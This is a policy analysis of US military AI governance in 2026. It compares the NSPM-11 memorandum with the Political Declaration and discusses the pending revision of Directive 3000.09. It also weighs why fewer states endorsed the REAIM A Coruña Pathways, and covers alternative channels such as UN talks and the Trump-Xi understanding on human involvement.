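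That is a fair description of the emphasis, but many of the safeguards remain. Agencies must ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Trump also ordered standard testing methods and a training curriculum within 120 days, and a test range for national security uses if Congress funds it.

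The table compares the memorandum with the Declaration.

| Subject | Political Declaration, November 2023 | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Steps such as legal reviews to keep use within international law | AI must operate in line with "applicable laws"; no mention of international law |
| Senior oversight | Senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | Commanders and agency heads remain accountable; no specific review process |
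| Bias | Minimise unintended bias | Ban on "ideological bias"; nothing on unintended bias |
| Audit | Methods and data that a state's own defence staff can audit | No explicit audit duty; a later policy must include reporting requirements |
| Training | Users and approvers understand a system's limits | Curriculum on capabilities, limitations and implications |
| Use | Well-defined uses | Technologies "optimized for their intended use" |
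| Testing | Testing throughout a system's life | Testing, evaluation, validation and verification |
| Safeguards | Ability to respond to failures, for example by switching a system off | Ability to monitor systems and correct them |
| Other states | Continue discussions and promote the measures | Share findings about foreign AI threats with allies and partners |

The two texts agree most closely on training, testing, intended use and safeguards. These practices help a military avoid accidents with its own equipment, so even a government trying to move quickly has good reason to want them.

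They differ more on matters that protect other people. NSPM-11 mentions minimising harm to civilians as a benefit of AI, but it doesn't mention international humanitarian law or legal reviews of weapons. "Applicable laws" presumably include the treaties that bind the United States, so the omission doesn't release anyone from them. The section on accountability is also narrower than it first appears, because it makes commanders answerable for obligations that mainly concern Americans' free speech, privacy and civil liberties. The privacy group EPIC called even the language on rights "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

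Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Declaration dealt with the risk that operators might lose control of a system, but it has no equivalent requirement covering interference by the supplier.

A memorandum of this kind does not list every rule, and omitting one does not repeal it in separate policies such as the Pentagon's five ethical principles and Directive 3000.09. Judging by the public evidence, domestic policy has changed only partly. The administration wants faster adoption and gives less space to audits, unintended bias and international law, but it keeps most of the technical safeguards.

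The change in diplomacy is much sharper. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists fostering global AI governance as one of three broad aims of Biden's memorandum. Trump's four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability, and none of them concerns international rules. His main instruction to the secretary of state is to develop a strategy for engaging allies on foreign threats. Intelligence agencies are to look for these threats in foreign technology and in foreign "AI governance and policies". Biden's officials had treated other countries' rules mostly as something to shape, while NSPM-11 treats some of them as a potential danger.

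### The revision of Directive 3000.09

How much the substance changes depends heavily on the directive. Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. By early December there appeared to be no public report of a new version, and the latest public version seems to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without publicising it. Either way, there is no revised public text yet to compare with the Declaration's measures on senior oversight and human judgement.

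The case for some revision of the directive was not partisan, though there is a dispute about which way to change it. Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* reports that Senator Joni Ernst worried in a Senate discussion that the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the directive's drafters had foreseen. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that the policy needed updating.

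CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposed widening the directive's scope. Under the directive, a weapon counts as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets on its own after someone has switched it on. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, who wrote the paper, argued that people still apply this definition mainly to drones and munitions, although the software that directs them may come to make the same decisions. They wanted the Pentagon to cover that software explicitly, which would bring more systems under review, but they also wanted the United States to experiment with autonomy much faster. Just Security's contributor preferred to tighten the existing definitions.

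Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, feared a revision in the other direction. In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked what would protect American and allied forces if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should make the human role in decisions to use force a legal requirement.

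A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, according to the directive, autonomous capabilities had always had a human operator "in the loop". The 2023 directive is looser than that. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so an officer might exercise judgement when launching a weapon and let it choose its targets afterwards. The official may have been describing current practice, but the Pentagon could change that practice without changing the directive.

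Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been preparing to use autonomous weapons on a much larger scale. On 30 September, less than four weeks after the deadline for the directive, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials want the command to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to build unmanned capabilities that are cheap, quick to produce and available in large numbers.

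Congress may set firmer limits than either the Declaration or the current directive. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill stresses human judgement and ultimate human responsibility but largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. NOTUS reported later that month that the bill would forbid the military to let AI decide on the use of a nuclear weapon. The military could plan attacks with AI only if people exercised "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. The full Senate had not yet taken it up.

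## Does US endorsement matter? The disputed points and the evidence

American forces follow American rules whether or not the United States endorses a summit document. The US refusal to endorse the Pathways to Action at A Coruña therefore matters mainly for its effect on other governments. It may have made them less willing to endorse the document and left the summits too weak to be useful. The refusal matters less if the United States is pursuing the same aims elsewhere.

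### Did the refusal cost the A Coruña text support?

When the A Coruña summit closed on 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present (41%) had endorsed the Pathways. At Seoul, 61 of 96 (64%) had endorsed the Blueprint. The latest list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has 45 endorsements of the Pathways.

Endorsements fell by 26, and lower attendance explains only about 7 of those. At the Seoul rate, the 85 governments attending would have produced about 54 endorsements, compared with 61 in Seoul. The other 19 were lost because a smaller share of those attending endorsed the text. Ten governments joined later, so some were only slow to endorse. But the Spanish list still has only 45 names, so at least 16 governments that endorsed the Blueprint in Seoul, including the United States, have not endorsed the newer text.

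One reason to blame Washington is that several summit attendees and delegates told Reuters, in a story published by Dawn, that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. A possible explanation, from Horowitz and Kahn, is that a government unsure where it stands with Washington finds it hard to sign a statement that a great power could oppose. The timing also fits. Writing for RSIS, Harjani and Liu point to fears in the weeks before the summit that the United States might annex Greenland, on top of older disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies.

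But bad relations and the US refusal to endorse the text are separate causes. An American endorsement would have removed the worry that joining might annoy Washington, but the Greenland dispute had nothing to do with military AI and would still have strained relations at the summit.

There is also good evidence that many governments were willing to differ from Washington. Of the other 31 NATO members, 24 are on Spain's list, including Denmark, which had the most at stake over Greenland. Australia, Japan, South Korea and the Philippines, all American treaty allies, are also on it. Two months before the summit, most of the UN's members voted for Resolution 80/58 over American opposition. Voting for three days of talks is a low-risk way to disagree, though, and transatlantic relations worsened between the vote and the summit.

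Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute who advised on the summit process, offered a different explanation. She told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. This would explain why so many states voted for UN talks but then did not endorse the document in Spain. A defence ministry that endorses a text on procurement rules and audit trails may later have to explain to parliament why it lacks them.

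The organisers deliberately made the text more concrete because, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, they recognised that the Blueprint gave little detail on how to put its points into practice. But Harjani and Liu found only two of the five core recommendations that REAIM's Global Commission had made in September 2025 in the Pathways. The three missing ones were a binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, a permanent mechanism for dialogue and a central network of experts. So if Afina is right, fairly moderate practical steps were enough to deter governments.

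Harjani and Liu also think governments lost some momentum while they waited for the summit, which was originally due in the second half of 2025. A delay on its own seems more likely to reduce turnout than to make ministers travel to Spain and then decline to endorse. The delay may have done more harm by moving the summit into the weeks of the Greenland dispute.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments as facing a "prisoner's dilemma". Two rival armies would both be safer if each tested its AI systems properly before fielding them. But each gains an advantage by fielding early if the other waits, and avoids falling behind if the other does not, so both rush. The dilemma explains well why governments resist binding limits. It explains less well why they would refuse a voluntary text, since a state could endorse the Pathways and field its weapons just as fast. The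 same dilemma also existed at the time of the Seoul summit, so it explains the fall in endorsements only if competition had become noticeably fiercer. Brekelmans thought the speed of Russia and China made work on responsible use more urgent, and the Netherlands endorsed the Pathways.

Some observers think the newer UN process drew support away from REAIM. Harjani and Liu call this misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both UN resolutions and meant them to complement the summits. Whatever the organisers intended, a small foreign ministry might still have decided that one process on military AI was enough.

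On this evidence, the US refusal probably accounts for some of the missing endorsements, but not most of them. Poor transatlantic relations and a more demanding document would likely have lowered the total anyway.

### Comparing the lists of endorsers

If American leadership were decisive, states that had followed the United States in endorsing the Political Declaration should have stayed away from A Coruña, and few others should have joined. The table shows whether selected governments had endorsed the Declaration and whether they appear on Spain's list. It relies partly on Depp, who named several endorsers and non-endorsers in March 2024.

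| Position on the Declaration | Endorsed the Pathways | Not on Spain's list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Endorsed | United Kingdom, Japan, Australia, Singapore, Austria, Canada, Portugal | United States, Libya, Dominican Republic, Malawi, Bahrain |
| Had not endorsed by March 2024 | Norway, Philippines, Pakistan | China, Russia, India, Israel, Iran, North Korea |

Norway, the Philippines and Pakistan are the most informative cases. They had not joined the American text by March 2024, but they endorsed the Pathways even though the United States did not, so American sponsorship was not a condition for them. The absence of Libya, Malawi and others is harder to interpret, because these governments may have objected, waited for Washington or sent no one to Spain.

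The comparison with Seoul gives some support to the same conclusion. Japan, France, the United Kingdom, Pakistan and Ukraine endorsed both summit texts. But their names come from press reports, which tend to mention large or surprising countries, and at least 15 governments besides the United States dropped out between the two summits.

The idea that countries followed Washington because they depend on its protection does not explain Spain's list well. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which border Russia and depend heavily on American protection, are missing from the list. But Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, and Ukraine, which is at war with it, all endorsed. New Zealand is also missing, and dependence on the United States does not explain its absence at all.

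The four might instead have been reluctant to accept limits while neighboring Russia was arming, which is the worry Brekelmans described. In that case, an American endorsement would not have changed their decision. Each country's absence is also a loss of support only if it had endorsed an earlier text, and press reports from Seoul named only a handful of the 61.

A full comparison of the lists could identify which governments changed course, but not why. Statements from their own diplomats would be better evidence. If the United States endorsed the text at a future summit and the missing governments then returned together, the case that they had been following Washington would also be much stronger.

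### Can middle powers carry the work without Washington and Beijing?

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the REAIM summits can and should continue even if the United States and China take little part. They note that both countries sent substantially smaller delegations to Spain than to Seoul, but they don't think the summits depend on either, since middle powers such as the Netherlands and South Korea have led REAIM from the start. Their main argument is that armed forces are adopting AI now, often under patchy national policies and with little chance to learn from one another, while UN talks move slowly and concentrate on restrictions. REAIM connects the diplomats in those talks with the militaries that have to make the systems work, so Horowitz and Kahn think it would be a mistake to scale it back until Washington settles on a policy. They would keep inviting both great powers without worrying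 about how much either takes part.

Harjani and Liu agree that middle-power leadership can sustain the summits, but they are concerned about falling support and about what the summits are for. When they wrote in February, nobody had announced a fourth summit. They thought the choice of host would be crucial because it would show how much political will the middle powers had. They also suggested that, after three outcome documents, a fourth summit might do better to focus on putting safeguards into practice.

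The question about a host was settled in June, when Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, announced in Geneva that Nairobi would hold the fourth summit, as Etyang reported in *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027* (2026). Thigo said it would focus on practical implementation through training, stronger institutions and international cooperation, which is close to what both pairs of analysts had asked for. It will take place on 14 and 15 April 2027, according to *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security*, from Kenya's Ministry of Defence. Kenya also held a preparatory event at the UN in New York with South Korea and the Netherlands, so the two founders are still involved.

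Kenya had hosted REAIM's regional consultations for Africa in 2024 and 2025, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN institute where Afina works, so its selection as summit host was not a last-minute rescue. Holding the summit there could attract African governments that have not endorsed any of the texts. Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal are the only African countries on Spain's list.

A harder problem is that the states with the most advanced military AI would remain outside. Before the A Coruña summit, Just Security warned that no major military power was still strongly engaged. It expected this to delay the point at which so many states follow a norm that others adopt it too, especially as so much of the world's AI comes from the United States. Britain, France and Pakistan, all nuclear-armed, later endorsed the Pathways. But some of the most consequential uses of military AI are American.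 *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026.

How much US endorsement matters depends on the task. Forty-five governments can share testing methods, train military lawyers and compare procurement rules without the United States, and smaller armed forces probably have the most to gain. US endorsement matters more for confidence-building, because an arrangement to stop an AI error from escalating a crisis between the United States and China is worth little if neither country takes part.

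Work with companies falls somewhere in between. At A Coruña, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a voluntary framework for firms that build military AI, and the collaborators included people from Microsoft and Hitachi America. UNIDIR says that collaborating does not imply endorsement. Still, the middle powers can reach some American suppliers without going through the US government. They also have some leverage as customers. If enough of them wrote similar testing requirements into their contracts, companies would have a commercial reason to comply.

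### Do other channels replace REAIM for the United States?

In 2025, the United States offered to discuss military AI outside the UN. Since then, it has stayed away from the main UN talks, helped fund a UN research centre and reached an understanding with China.

The UN talks were the informal exchanges that Resolution 80/58 had called for, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare describes them as the first of their kind under UN auspices. Participants discussed faster decision-making in combat, AI errors, civilian casualties and the danger of AI in nuclear command systems. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants reached no consensus on the proposals, though most thought further consultations would be useful.

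The United States did not attend. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* describes its absence as the most notable one. The absence also left criticism from US rivals unanswered. China supported a new UN process and accused the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies. Russia, like the United States, had voted against the resolution, but it attended, submitted a working paper and called REAIM "destructive". It would accept a UN dialogue only if decisions required consensus.

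Most of the states in Geneva wanted a permanent UN process open to everyone, and many favoured a working group. A Just Security article suggested that a consensus rule might make the United States and Russia more willing to join one, because either could then block a result it disliked. US behaviour elsewhere gives this some support. The United States still takes part in the consensus-based talks on autonomous weapons. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that US and Russian opposition led to a watered-down agreement there in November 2026. But the power to block results does not always secure US support. The UN Disarmament Commission also works by consensus, yet earlier in 2026 the United States opposed even putting emerging technologies on its agenda.

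On 17 June, the last day of the exchanges, UNIDIR launched a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said the centre had received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The report gives no amounts, so it is hard to tell how much the US contribution reveals about American policy. A government can fund research and oppose UN rules without contradiction, since a research centre cannot adopt rules. UNIDIR planned to add a forum for governments, companies and experts in October, but Geiss was vague about what it would do.

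The understanding with China is more significant, and it has a precedent. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reported that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed for the first time, in Lima in November 2024, that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul Blueprint, mainly because of its wording on human involvement in nuclear decisions, according to Just Security. China apparently objected less to the principle than to accepting it in that document, and may have preferred a promise that the United States made at the same time.

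President Trump's talks with Xi have had a wider scope. In September 2026 the two leaders agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen in November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

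Neither government appears to have published an agreed text, so the public record consists largely of Bessent's remarks, and his versions differ. He has said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version would cover almost everything an armed force does with AI, while the third covers only the start of large operations.

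If an officer orders an attack and launches 200 drones that choose their own targets, the attack would satisfy Bessent's third version because a human was involved in launching the operation. Under his first version, each choice of target might count as a military decision that needs a person. The answer also depends on whether "involved" means approving every strike, watching a screen with the power to intervene, or giving the original order. The 2024 understanding was much narrower but clearer on this point, because it left the decision to humans.

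Bessent mentioned other safeguards but did not say what they were or how either side would check the other's compliance. A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work. On its loosest reading, the arrangement would add nothing to what Directive 3000.09 already requires of American forces.

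Even so, the understanding includes China, which no REAIM text has done since 2023. It also suggests that the Trump administration will accept a political norm on human control when it negotiates directly with a rival. But it lacks most of the practical content of the Pathways. Bessent did not mention testing, legal reviews, audit trails or training, and a bilateral understanding gives other governments no part in developing such measures. The United States once did some of that work through the Political Declaration, but by July 2026 Just Security was describing the American effort on it as suspended.

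Washington can therefore still use REAIM to discuss those practices outside the UN. Just Security observed that the United States has not rejected the summits in the way it has rejected a UN role in governing AI. Washington sent a delegation to Spain, though a small one, and Horowitz and Kahn expect the organisers to keep inviting it.
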